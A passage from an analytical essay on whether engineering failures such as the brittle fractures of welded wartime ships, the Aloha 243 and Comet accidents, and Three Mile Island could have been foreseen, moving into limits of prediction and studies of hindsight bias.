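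A shipbuilder could argue that the Hasselt bridge collapse seemed to involve different problems from his own. The Belgian research programme that ran from 1937 to 1944 concentrated on shrinkage from welding. In Britain, H. E. Lance Martin (1938) argued in *The Structural Engineer* that the collapse showed an urgent need for reliable information on welding steel structures. The Bridge Failure Database's *Vierendeelbridge near Hasselt (Albert canal)* attributes the collapse to a new high-strength steel that proved brittle, and lists the cause as "limited knowledge". A shipbuilder who used ordinary mild steel and trusted his welders might reasonably have thought that neither the welding problems nor the brittle steel applied to him.

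### Why the evidence was hard to apply to a ship

Hoyt describes several mistaken beliefs that delayed acceptance of the notched-bar test. Engineers first thought that only a blow could cause brittle fracture, and the name "impact test" sustained that belief after leading experimenters had given it up. A researcher named Considère had found that faster loading only raises the temperature at which steel breaks in a brittle way, so a slow load can also cause brittle fracture if the steel is cold enough. Someone who thought a blow was necessary would not have expected a tanker to fracture while lying at its dock.

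Engineers knew that stress concentrates at a notch, but they wrongly assumed that ductile steel would relieve the stress by stretching slightly at the notch's root. The metal on either side restrains this stretching, and the restraint grows with the thickness of the piece. Hoyt described a forging that had failed in service. A test bar of standard width cut from it was ductile, but a bar twice as wide with the same notch was brittle. A standard Charpy bar is 10 mm wide, while much of the ship plate was at least 19 mm thick, so a steel could look tough in the standard test and still be brittle at the thickness of a hull.

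The naval paper warned of a related difficulty. Driving a crack through a larger piece takes proportionally less work, but nobody knew how much less. Without that figure, engineers could not use the energy that broke a finger-sized bar to calculate the load that would break a ship. Bigger experiments might not have helped. It was 1958 before Mylonas and colleagues started a brittle fracture in unwelded plate under controlled laboratory conditions, which they reported as a first. If a sceptical naval architect had tested a large notched plate in tension in 1941, it might well have held at working loads and reassured him.

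Almen (1953), in *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships*, calls riveted hulls "relatively trouble free" and says the ship failures began with the introduction of welding. Shank, looking at other structures, found no evidence that welding had raised or lowered the percentage that failed, and found that brittle cracks can cross riveted joints. Both can be right if rivets stop some cracks but not others. Shank's finding does not prove that welding made no difference, because calculating a failure percentage requires a count of the structures that survived, and such counts were scarce.

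In 1941 the good record of riveted ships was a legitimate reason for confidence in the steel, but a weaker one than it seemed. That record came from hulls whose riveted joints could stop a crack, so it was not evidence of how the steel would perform once the yards welded the plates together.

A buyer who wanted to require notch-tough plate would also have had little to refer to. ASTM began work on a standard test method in 1923 and issued a tentative version in 1933. It described how to break a bar but not how much energy ship plate should absorb, and few purchasing rules required the test until the wartime fractures. The shape of the pendulum's striking edge was not settled until 1940, when the responsible subcommittee chose a radius of 8 mm without recording why. France used 2 mm and Britain 0.57 mm.

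Some engineers reasonably doubted that the results were reproducible. When ASTM's users later began to check their machines against standard bars, 44 per cent of the machines failed at the first attempt. The objection matters less for identifying very bad steel. The naval paper describes a crane hook that failed under a very low load, although its steel stretched by 40 per cent in a pulling test. A notched bar from the hook absorbed 4 foot-pounds, while one from a piece given a simple heat treatment absorbed 86, a difference that even a badly adjusted machine would have detected.

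However, engineers mostly used the test after something had broken, as they did with the crane hook and an aeroplane crankshaft in the same paper. *Explosion of a Steam Drum of a Water-Tube Boiler, Land Type*, from the same naval series, describes a riveted boiler whose plate proved brittle in notched-bar tests after the drum had burst.

### Who was in a position to know

Metallurgists who specialised in notched bars knew the material best. From published work alone, they could have concluded that some ordinary plate would be brittle at a notch in winter. They could only have guessed whether a crack would cross a whole hull, though the known effect of size should have worried them. But metallurgists did not design ships, and without seeing the drawings they could not have known how many square corners the designs contained.

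A mill rolling ship plate in 1941 could have discovered that its steel turned brittle in the cold, but not what would happen to a ship built from it. At an international meeting in 1912, a steel producer reported that improved notched-bar tests had helped it refine less brittle steel, and that it now rejected far fewer parts for brittleness. The mill could have used such tests too, but it had little reason to, because its plate already met its customers' specifications for strength and ductility.

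The American Bureau of Shipping was better placed than either. It is a classification society, which sets rules for ship construction and checks that yards follow them. It had strength requirements for the steel, so it could have asked for another test, and it could consult metallurgists as well as naval architects. The U.S. Maritime Commission, which ordered much of the fleet, had similar powers as a buyer. Both had good reason to ask what else would change when the yards replaced rivets with welds on thousands of hulls.

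Ship designers depended on such bodies. They chose the shape of the hatch corners and could have rounded them without knowing anything about Charpy tests. But as long as they believed that steel would stretch and relieve the stress, a sharp corner looked like a minor fault. A designer who followed the rules had no particular reason to doubt the plate.

The closest thing to an official answer is a letter of September 1949 in which the Ship Structure Committee explained the fracture of the tanker *Capitan* to the naval attaché of Argentina, whose government had recently bought the ship. The letter accompanies Williams and Meyerson's report on the tanker. The Committee wrote that the steel had met the standards for strength and ductility, and that the design and workmanship had met the prevailing American standards. It added that when the steel was purchased, notch sensitivity "was not recognized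 as an important factor" in the quality of steel.

The Committee's member agencies included the Maritime Commission, for which the yard had built the *Capitan*, and the American Bureau of Shipping, so in the letter the Committee was partly describing its own members' past conduct to a disappointed customer. The letter is probably accurate about what buyers believed, since it matches the purchasing rules of the time. But those beliefs can only show that the failure was unforeseen. Whether buyers could have known better depends on what had been published and what a test would have cost, and the letter covers neither.

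The Committee is more convincing about the crew. It found nothing abnormal in how they had operated the ship and knew of nothing they could have done to foresee or prevent the break. The old cracks in the ship's moulding showed at the surface only as small, rust-filled depressions. No sailor could have judged the toughness of the steel by looking at it, either on the *Capitan* or on a new ship in 1942.

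### What a check would have cost

In 1941, the American Bureau of Shipping could have tested how ordinary ship plate behaved in the cold. It could have collected 50 plates from several mills and broken notched bars from each at five temperatures, from that of a warm room to below freezing. Testing four bars at each temperature, as the later study of fractured plates did, would have required 20 bars per plate and 1,000 in all. That is not many more than the 700-odd tests Russell had reported in 1898.

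The tests would have needed only ordinary equipment. When ASTM surveyed 64 American laboratories in 1922, 23 replied with details of their impact machines and methods. Several bars can be cooled in one bath, and each blow takes only a moment. At a guess of 50 bars a day, one machine would have finished in four working weeks. Cutting and notching the bars would probably have taken longer than testing them. The whole program would have cost very little compared with one ship. *The Notch Toughness of Commercial Ship Plate* records that the Royal Canadian Navy later asked for tests on about 250 plates for a single icebreaker.

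Testing a random sample of 50 plates would almost certainly have revealed brittle steel. Even if only one plate in ten had been brittle at freezing point, the chance of picking no brittle plates would have been 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. The true share was probably much higher, since most hot-rolled steels are notch sensitive in the cold, as the National Bureau of Standards noted in 1943.

Interpreting the numbers would have been harder. The Canadian investigators could compare their plates with steel from ships that had cracked, but in 1941 there were no such ships. Anyone who reported that half the plates absorbed 7 foot-pounds at 40°F would have been told that riveted ships made of similar steel had sailed for decades. The sensible response would have been to ask whether welding changed anything, and to look at Hasselt again. Rejecting the steel would have disrupted construction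 in a year when the yards needed every plate they could get. Rounding the hatch corners and leaving a few riveted seams in each hull would have been far less disruptive, and the yards could have done both without being certain of the danger.

By 1941 there were two reasons to run the test. The change to welding had removed the basis for relying on past experience, and since January 1940 the Belgian bridge failures had no longer looked like a single piece of bad luck. Both were reasons to suspect the welds first. An investigator who examined only the welds would have found real defects, improved the welds, and perhaps never tested the plate.

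### Where the fractures fall on the scale

For the kind of failure in 1941, the five grades come out differently for each party.

| Party | Grade for the kind of failure, in 1941 |
|---|---|
| Metallurgist specialising in notched bars | Derivable from knowledge in hand, as far as brittle plate is concerned; the break-up of a hull was a plausible guess |
| Steelmaker | Discoverable by an affordable test, but only for the plate |
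| Classification society or government buyer | Discoverable by an affordable test, as a serious risk |
| Designer | The same, but only with a metallurgist's help |
| Crew | Out of reach by knowledge or by any test they could run |

None of these people appears to have reached the top grade. Fitzgerald's complaint, made half a century earlier, was about one riveted freighter and was not a prediction that welded ships would crack in the cold.

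The case that the fractures were foreseeable rests on what the classification society and the government buyers could have known. They were about to approve a new way of joining plates on a very large scale. Researchers had reported, some of them decades earlier, that the tests these bodies relied on could not detect brittleness at a notch. Welded bridges had recently snapped under their own weight. A month or two of routine laboratory work would have shown that ordinary plate was brittle at temperatures common in the North Atlantic.

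But nobody had yet put those pieces of evidence together, and they are easy to overrate once you know about the *Schenectady*. Engineers in 1941 had other worries about welded ships, including distortion and poor workmanship, which the Belgian experience seemed to confirm. The test had no pass mark, and no theory connected a test bar's results to the behavior of a hull. Shank's last conclusions are the hardest to reconcile with blaming the shipbuilders. Ten years after the *Schenectady* broke, he found that most engineering codes still permitted steel known to be particularly susceptible to brittle failure, and that no known test on small specimens could predict with certainty how a structure would perform.

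To foresee cracking, a classification society needed only enough evidence to treat it as a serious possibility, and tests on small bars could supply that. Shank's point about tests is therefore not decisive. The codes are a poor guide to what people could predict, because engineers in 1953 knew about the danger and still allowed the steel, while keeping stresses low. The American Bureau of Shipping and the Maritime Commission could therefore have foreseen this kind of failure in 1941, though the judgment is fairly close. The weakest part of the argument is the reason to test the plate as well as the welds. If it turned out that neither body had followed the reports from Belgium, the argument would rest on the switch to welding alone, and the judgment would be even closer.

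Charpy tests in 1941 could have supported a warning that ships might crack, but not a forecast of how many would. Nobody could have derived anything like the Board's figure of one hull in five from the tests, because it depended on the flaws the yards would leave, the routes, the weather and how far cracks would run.

The individual failures were harder to predict and belong in the fourth grade at best. To predict that the *Schenectady* would break on the night of 16 January 1943, someone would have had to find one defective weld among all the others, know the toughness of the plate beside it and the stress at that spot, and combine these using a formula that engineers did not yet have. With later theory and a very thorough inspection, someone might have identified the *Schenectady* as a ship in danger, but could hardly have predicted the hour it would break.

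Knowing the kind of failure did not make it possible to predict which ship would break. By December 1948 every agency on the Ship Structure Committee knew that welded ships could break in the cold, and the remedies were in use. The *Capitan* still broke, becoming the first ship of its type to suffer a serious fracture.

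## Are any failures of engineered systems impossible to predict?

The *Capitan* broke because of old cracks, brittle steel, falling temperature and a rough sea. Someone who knew all of these exactly, and the laws connecting them, could apparently have predicted the hour of the fracture. The same reasoning applies to any machine that obeys fixed laws, which seems to imply that no engineering failure is impossible to predict.

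Two centuries ago, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment. If it could also carry out the calculations, it would know the whole future. The philosopher Karl Popper later defined determinism, the doctrine that past events and the laws of nature fix all later ones, in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as separate. According to the entry, mathematical work since Laplace has shown that no intelligence inside the world could have the computing power to predict the future of a world like ours. A finite being may be unable to predict even a small part of the world for a limited time.

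Even if a system follows fixed laws, predicting what it will do requires knowing those laws, measuring the starting state precisely enough, and finishing the calculation before the event. Some predictions are also possible without determinism. As far as physicists can tell, nothing determines when a given carbon-14 atom will decay, but they can confidently predict that half the atoms in a sample will have decayed after about 5,700 years.

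Four things commonly make prediction difficult in engineering: small errors that grow, chance variation in materials, the number of ways parts can interact, and the assumptions behind every test.

### Small errors that grow

The double pendulum is chaotic, which means that two releases from almost the same position soon lead to completely different motions. Suppose a forecaster's error in measuring the starting position is *δ*, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *Δ*. While the error is small, it grows by roughly the same factor every second, so after a time *t* it is about *δe^(λt)*. The growth rate *λ* is known as the Lyapunov exponent. Setting the error equal to *Δ* and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

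$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Measuring 1,000 times more accurately divides *δ* by 1,000. This adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the logarithm, so the horizon lengthens by 6.9/*λ*, whatever its original length.

If a pendulum has *λ* equal to 1 per second and a forecast has to be right to within one degree, someone who measures the starting angle to a hundredth of a degree can predict the motion for about 4.6 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more finely extends this to 11.5 seconds, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 18.4. Predicting a full minute would require knowing the starting position to within a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus, which quantum mechanics rules out. Errors that grow only in proportion to time limit prediction much less. If a clockmaker measures a clock's drift a thousand times more accurately, the corrected clock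 stays accurate enough to use for a thousand times as long.

The timing of an event in a chaotic system can be unpredictable in principle, the bottom grade of the five-grade scale. But designers rarely need to know the timing. The pendulum can never reach further than the combined length of its arms, so an engineer can put a guard rail just beyond that distance without predicting its swings. Likewise, any sailor could have said that a December voyage along the American coast might meet near-freezing air and rough seas, even though no one could have forecast the weather on the *Capitan*'s last night several months ahead.

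This works only if someone knows the range of conditions. The pendulum's range follows from its geometry, but sailors learn the range of sea conditions from records, and a few years of records may not include the worst storm.

### Why one plate holds and another breaks

Two plates of the same steel, with the same crack and under the same load, may behave differently. Steel contains tiny hard particles called carbides, some of them cracked. *Statistical aspects of cleavage fracture in steel* treats mild steel as a chain that breaks at its weakest link, with the cracked carbides as the weak links. Imagine the steel around the tip of a crack as *n* small pieces, each with a small probability *p* of containing a carbide bad enough to start a brittle fracture. The plate holds only if every piece holds, so the probability that it breaks is

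$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A heavier load puts more pieces at risk. The highly stressed region around the crack tip grows in both width and height with the square of *K*, the stress intensity, so its area grows with the fourth power of *K*. Its volume also depends on the plate's thickness, *B*. This leads to the usual weakest-link formula for brittle fracture from a crack:

$$P = 1-\exp\left[-\frac{B}{B_0}\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^4\right]$$

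Here *B₀* is a reference thickness, and *K₀* is the stress intensity at which 63 per cent of plates of that thickness break. About 6 per cent break at half of *K₀*, 21 per cent at 70 per cent of *K₀*, and more than 99 per cent at one and a half times *K₀*. Doubling the thickness at 70 per cent of *K₀* raises the share that break from 21 to 38 per cent, because the crack then runs past more carbides.

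The carbide that starts the fracture is usually a short distance ahead of the crack tip. The stress is highest very close to the tip, but that region is so small that it may contain no bad carbide. Further away there are plenty of carbides, but the stress is too low.

A fleet can therefore be more predictable than any of its ships. Suppose that each of the 4,694 ships in the Board's count had the same independent chance of cracking, about one in five. The expected number of cracked ships would be 970, and nineteen times out of twenty the actual number would be within about 55 of that, an error of less than 6 per cent. With more ships, the forecast of the share that crack would be more accurate, because chance variations would largely cancel out, but the forecast for any one ship would still be one chance in five.

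Fractures in real ships are not independent, because a severe winter chills the whole fleet and a careless yard builds many bad hulls. The real total would therefore vary more than this. The forecaster also needs a source for the one-in-five figure, and a record of fractures from the first few winters would have been a more practical basis than the formula.

"Chance" here is partly a name for what nobody has measured, as a determinist would argue. Someone who had mapped every carbide in a hull and knew the loads might be able to say which plate would break, but making the map would mean cutting up and polishing the hull. A less destructive check, testing a sample of each plate before construction, would have separated ships with tougher steel from ships with more brittle steel and replaced the single figure of one in five with a different figure for each group. How much scatter remains depends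 on how closely it is practical to examine the steel.

Because parts vary, a trial can miss a whole kind of failure if the failure is rare enough. A trial of 50 plates in 1941 would almost certainly have found brittle steel, because brittle steel was common. But if a defect affects one part in 10,000, a trial of 50 parts will miss it more than 99 times out of 100. A trial would need about 30,000 parts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective part.

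### Too many combinations

A single crack in one plate can break a ship's hull, but in a nuclear plant or a large aircraft, several small faults may have to combine before anything serious happens. Disaster researchers disagree about whether anyone can foresee such combinations. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) contrasts two views. Barry Turner, a British sociologist who investigated disasters in the 1970s, found that people had invariably ignored warnings. He called disasters failures of foresight, although he admitted that acting on the warnings was often very difficult. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters come without any warning that people could have recognised.

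Perrow's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which came close to catastrophe in 1979. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the indicator light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator light gave a false reading. Valves stick and lights fail in plants that run safely for years, so none of these faults would have looked alarming on its own.

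Perrow thought such accidents likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that are hard to see. In a tightly coupled one, a disturbance spreads quickly, leaving little time to intervene. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, since one stoppage halts everything in an obvious sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department is unlikely to spread quickly to physics. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable in such systems, not because he thought them common.

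A made-up plant shows where Turner and Perrow differ. It has 1,000 parts, and each is out of order on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. Any given three parts are out of order together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But the plant has about 166 million sets of three parts. If only 1,000 of those sets cause an accident when all three parts are out of order, an accident happens about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

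The warnings Turner described do occur in this plant. For every accident, there are about 300 occasions when two parts of a dangerous set are out of order and only the third is working. But over the same period, some pair of parts is out of order about 50,000 times, and nearly all of these occasions are harmless. An investigator who knows which set caused the accident can find the earlier near misses in the logs, but the operators saw the same entries without knowing which ones mattered.

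The accidents Perrow describes are predictable in principle, although Downer calls them unpredictable "in principle as well as in practice". A plant's design determines what happens when three given parts fail, so a good simulator could find out. If a plant had 1,000 parts and each simulation took a minute, one machine would need about 316 years to test every set of three, but a few hundred machines would need about a year. Sets of four would take far longer, because there are about 41 billion of them. The computation required can be enormous, and the right response may be Perrow's, which was to avoid building some systems at all. But these accidents still differ from the decay of a radioactive atom, whose timing no amount of computation could predict.

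Perrow's theory is itself a forecast of which kinds of system are prone to accidents from unexpected combinations of failures, though not of which combination will occur or when. He did not regard the disasters involving the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical plant and Chernobyl as normal accidents. The ship fractures were not normal accidents either, because hulls cracked in much the same way hundreds of times, whereas a particular normal accident is unlikely ever to happen again.

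### What a test takes for granted

Downer himself is interested in accidents that involve no strange combination. He defines an *epistemic accident* as one caused by a technical assumption that turns out to be false, even though people had reasonable grounds for holding it. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that was flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988 when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

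Boeing designed the fuselage to allow for cracks of up to 40 inches. Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, so that a crack reaching a strap would turn and the skin would flap open around one panel, letting the air out gently. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivet holes as the metal fatigued, but they believed none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks along one row of rivets joined almost at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

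The tests had not shown this because engineers had designed them around the same beliefs. Boeing expected the largest holes to come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. To test for fatigue, it raised and lowered the pressure in half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designing for, and no major cracks appeared. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988*, which was more than the design goal but well short of the number in the test. But the test section was new, dry and properly glued, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had operated in warm, salty air, and faulty glue had let salt water in between its metal sheets. The corrosion forced the sheets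 apart and strained the rivets.

Repeatedly pressurizing an aircraft can simulate decades of take-offs in weeks, but it leaves out the effects of decades of exposure to salt water. Downer points out that a fully realistic test would have run for decades on hundreds or thousands of aircraft. In practice, the oldest aircraft in use served as that test.

The official findings make Aloha a less convincing example of an unpredictable failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the probable cause was the airline's failure to detect significant damage during maintenance. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* adds that Boeing had discovered early production problems with the glued joints, which led to corrosion and premature cracking. Boeing had also proposed inspecting all the joints, but the Federal Aviation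 Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had not required this. Four of the five board members voted for these findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

So people had foreseen that the joints might crack, but not that small cracks could join up and get past the straps. The Aloha accident looks like Turner's kind if the question is about cracking joints, and more like Downer's if it is about losing the roof. Downer says he uses the case to illustrate his argument rather than prove it, and that epistemic accidents must exist whether or not this was one.

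### The Comet's misleading success

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, is a better example for Downer. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) attributes the first accident to metal fatigue in the cabin, near one of the windows. The cause of the second was probably the same, but investigators recovered too little wreckage to be sure.

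British rules required De Havilland to test the cabin to one and a third times *P*, the normal difference between the pressure inside and outside it, but the company tested it to 2*P*. It believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would never fail from fatigue at *P*, and the Air Registration Board, which drew up the British airworthiness requirements, agreed. When doubts about fatigue in pressure cabins grew in 1953, the company took the front cabin section it had already tested to 2*P* and applied *P* about 16,000 times. A fatigue crack eventually opened at the corner of a window. The result seemed reassuring because the planned life of the aircraft was 10,000 flights.

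The two lost aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators then put another Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. The cabin failed after about 3,060 flights, real and simulated combined.

The earlier test to 2*P* had made the front section last longer. At that pressure the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while the metal around it stretched and then sprang back. This left the corners under less stress whenever the pressure returned to normal, so they fatigued more slowly than those of an ordinary Comet. The Court considered this at least a partial explanation. It also noted that the windows in the test section were close to a stiff bulkhead, which may have changed the stress around them.

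De Havilland's calculations hadn't revealed the danger either. The company calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half the strength of the metal, but this was an average over two or three inches. Investigators later estimated 43,000 at the very edge. Doubling that for the test to 2*P* gives 86,000, far above the roughly 65,000 at which the metal should have broken. Because the section had survived that test, De Havilland at first distrusted the estimate, but the metal had relieved the stress by stretching. The stretching allowed the section to pass the strength test but also made it unsuitable for the fatigue test.

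Engineers could have foreseen the flaw in the test, although this otherwise looks like an ideal epistemic accident, because experts shared a reasonable belief and a test that rested on it gave a false result. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he had known an earlier overload might lengthen the section's life, but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. The Court found this reasonable given what was known at the time. Still, the company could have repeated the test on a cabin that had never been pressurized to 2*P*, and the tank result suggests that it would have failed well before 10,000 flights. British rules have required an unused cabin for such tests since 1956, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

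### Unforeseeable, or bound to be missed?

Downer describes epistemic accidents as unforeseeable, but his argument supports a weaker conclusion. Every test program relies on some untested assumptions, so some false ones will always get through. This does not show that any particular false assumption was impossible to detect, since a different test might have exposed it.

A defender of Downer could reply that the watchman knows the layout of the warehouse, while engineers have no complete list of their assumptions because they don't notice that they are making most of them. They can test only what they have thought to doubt, and knowing what to doubt may be the hardest part. This is a good reply, and it should make anyone slower to say that a single cheap test would have prevented an accident. But it shows that these failures are hard to foresee, not that they are impossible to foresee, and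 the difficulty varies from case to case. The Comet's engineers, for example, had thought to doubt the relevant assumption.

An accident can have all the features Downer expects of epistemic accidents and still have been foreseeable. He expects them to be more common where the technology is new, to recur, to contradict what engineers believed, and to teach engineers something. The ship fractures fit this description, yet a month or two of laboratory work could have shown a classification society that the steel was brittle.

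Downer expects some people to invoke epistemic accidents to escape blame, and he offers no simple rule for telling which accidents qualify. He does not count every failure as an epistemic accident. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the January 2024 blowout of a panel on a Boeing 737 MAX to a simple, preventable mistake in manufacturing or maintenance.

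The safety record of airliners is a puzzle for his view. In a later paper, Downer argues that regulators cannot, in principle, calculate how reliable a new airframe will be, and then tries to explain why their calculations work in practice. The difficulty is the same as with the defect in one part in 10,000, but much worse, because serious failures of airliners have to be far rarer. Part of his explanation, already in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from earlier crashes. For example, they were reluctant to give up aluminium because they had decades of experience of how it fails.

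So a forecast for a new aircraft depends heavily on its resemblance to old ones. This method is sound, but it is less useful when the design is really new, as the Comet's was.

### Predicting from theory, from experience, or by trying it

In his work on emergence, the appearance of new properties in a whole that its parts lack, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished theoretical prediction from inductive prediction. In theoretical prediction, we work out what the whole will do from what we know about its parts. In inductive prediction, we expect the whole to behave as we have seen similar wholes behave before. A cook who has never heard of proteins can predict inductively that an egg will set in boiling water.

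Most of the knowledge that could have saved the ships was inductive. Nobody in 1941 could have calculated a plate's transition temperature from its composition, but an engineer with a pendulum machine could break a few bars cut from the plate and expect the rest of it to behave the same way.

Mark Bedau describes a third case, in which people know all the rules but have no shortcut to the result. His *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating the system's behaviour step by step. His *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the best known, the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Although the rules are simple, people had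 to run one pattern of five live cells to learn that it keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable arrangement.

Once somebody has run the Game of Life pattern, everyone else can predict what it will do. Engineers do much the same with a prototype, but a second run of the pattern is identical to the first, while a fuselage in a laboratory is only similar to one in Hawaii, and the differences may matter. Engineers can also use a trial for prediction only if it finishes before the real thing does. People know large language models, too, mainly by running them.

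In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues that emergent behaviour must both require simulation and be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a full list of what happened. A stream of random-looking digits may also require simulation, but it contains no pattern worth naming. A kind of failure is compressible, since "steel plate breaks at notches in the cold" summarises hundreds of separate fractures. So even when people can discover a kind of failure only by running the system, what they learn from one run can be useful in the next.

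### Which limits can hide a kind of failure

Growing errors and random variation mostly make it hard to predict which ship will break and when. People can still know that ships break, unless such failures are so rare that no reasonable number of trials would produce one.

When a failure comes from interacting parts, whether it could have been predicted depends on how specifically one describes the kind of failure. The designers of Three Mile Island knew that a reactor could lose its cooling, which is why the plant had backup valves. They had not predicted a loss of cooling through a damp filter, a hanging tag and a stuck valve, but a description that detailed comes very close to describing a single event rather than a kind of failure.

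For predicting kinds of failure, false assumptions are the most serious of the four limits. They can hide a kind of failure from all the experts at once, because the same belief shapes both the design and the test meant to check it. But this limit depends on the date and the budget. A kind of failure can happen more than once, so after the first case people can in principle predict it from experience, even if they still can't explain it. No kind of failure is therefore permanently impossible to predict usefully, as long as people can recognise what kind of failure the first case was.

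They may not recognise it. After the January accident, the airline grounded its Comets, and de Havilland modified them to deal with "every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the FAA quotes the plan. The list included fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. The Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954, and another broke up sixteen days later.

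## How does knowing the outcome change judgements of predictability?

Once we know that fatigue destroyed a Comet's cabin, it is hard to see how de Havilland could have left the cabin off its list. That impression may be partly fair criticism of the company and partly a result of knowing the outcome. We can't tell how much each contributes in the Comet's case, but psychologists can test the effect of knowing an outcome in small experiments. They give two groups of people the same facts, tell only one group what happened, and compare the answers.

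### Fischhoff's three experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments of this kind in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and judged how probable each of four outcomes had been. One account described a campaign between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few, but they fought bravely on terrain that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

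One group of students read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying which of the four outcomes had really happened. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false. The table gives the average probabilities for the two victories.

| What the students read about the ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% |
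| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Each kind of stalemate also gained about 15 points among the students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. The reported outcome gained in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 points and by 10.8 on average. Each student read a randomly assigned ending, and most of the endings were untrue, so the students cannot have been responding to real signs that the reported outcome was likely.

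Fischhoff also expressed the shift in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On average, learning of an outcome roughly doubled its odds. That is less dramatic than it sounds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. An outcome at 5 per cent would rise to about 10. Only 2 per cent of the students who knew an ending called it certain. But the odds grew most for the outcomes that had looked least likely, which is worrying for anyone who judges accidents, since accidents are usually unlikely beforehand. (The least likely outcome in the experiment still had a 6 per cent chance in the students' eyes, so the results do not cover dangers of one in a thousand.)

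The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event because we can then see which disaster it was signalling. Similarly, an engineer who reads a maintenance log after an accident already knows which failure to look for signs of.

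In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave the accounts and their endings to 80 other students and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who really did not know. The difference from the earlier 10.8 was small enough to be due to chance. The students either did not notice that the ending had changed their judgement or could not undo the change. The exception was the Gurkha account, where students told to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, almost the same as the 29.4 per cent from students who had read no ending. Fischhoff could find no reason for this except sampling error.

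In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of students at other universities who had not known the outcome. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. This experiment most resembles an accident inquiry, because an investigator also has to work out how things looked to somebody else.

### How large is the effect?

Psychologists usually measure such an effect by *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of zero means that half the people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not know, and a *d* of 0.6 means that 73 per cent do. In Fischhoff's first experiment, just over 70 per cent did.

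Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60 (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). In another study, with 608 people, they repeated an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific results (*On the psychology of experimental surprises*, 1977) and found an average *d* of 0.40.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, but in their main test they found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12. A public atlas of replications lists another failed replication of Fischhoff's experiment, by Pinto in 2024, but the summary is so similar that it probably describes the same Brazilian project and should not count as a separate result.

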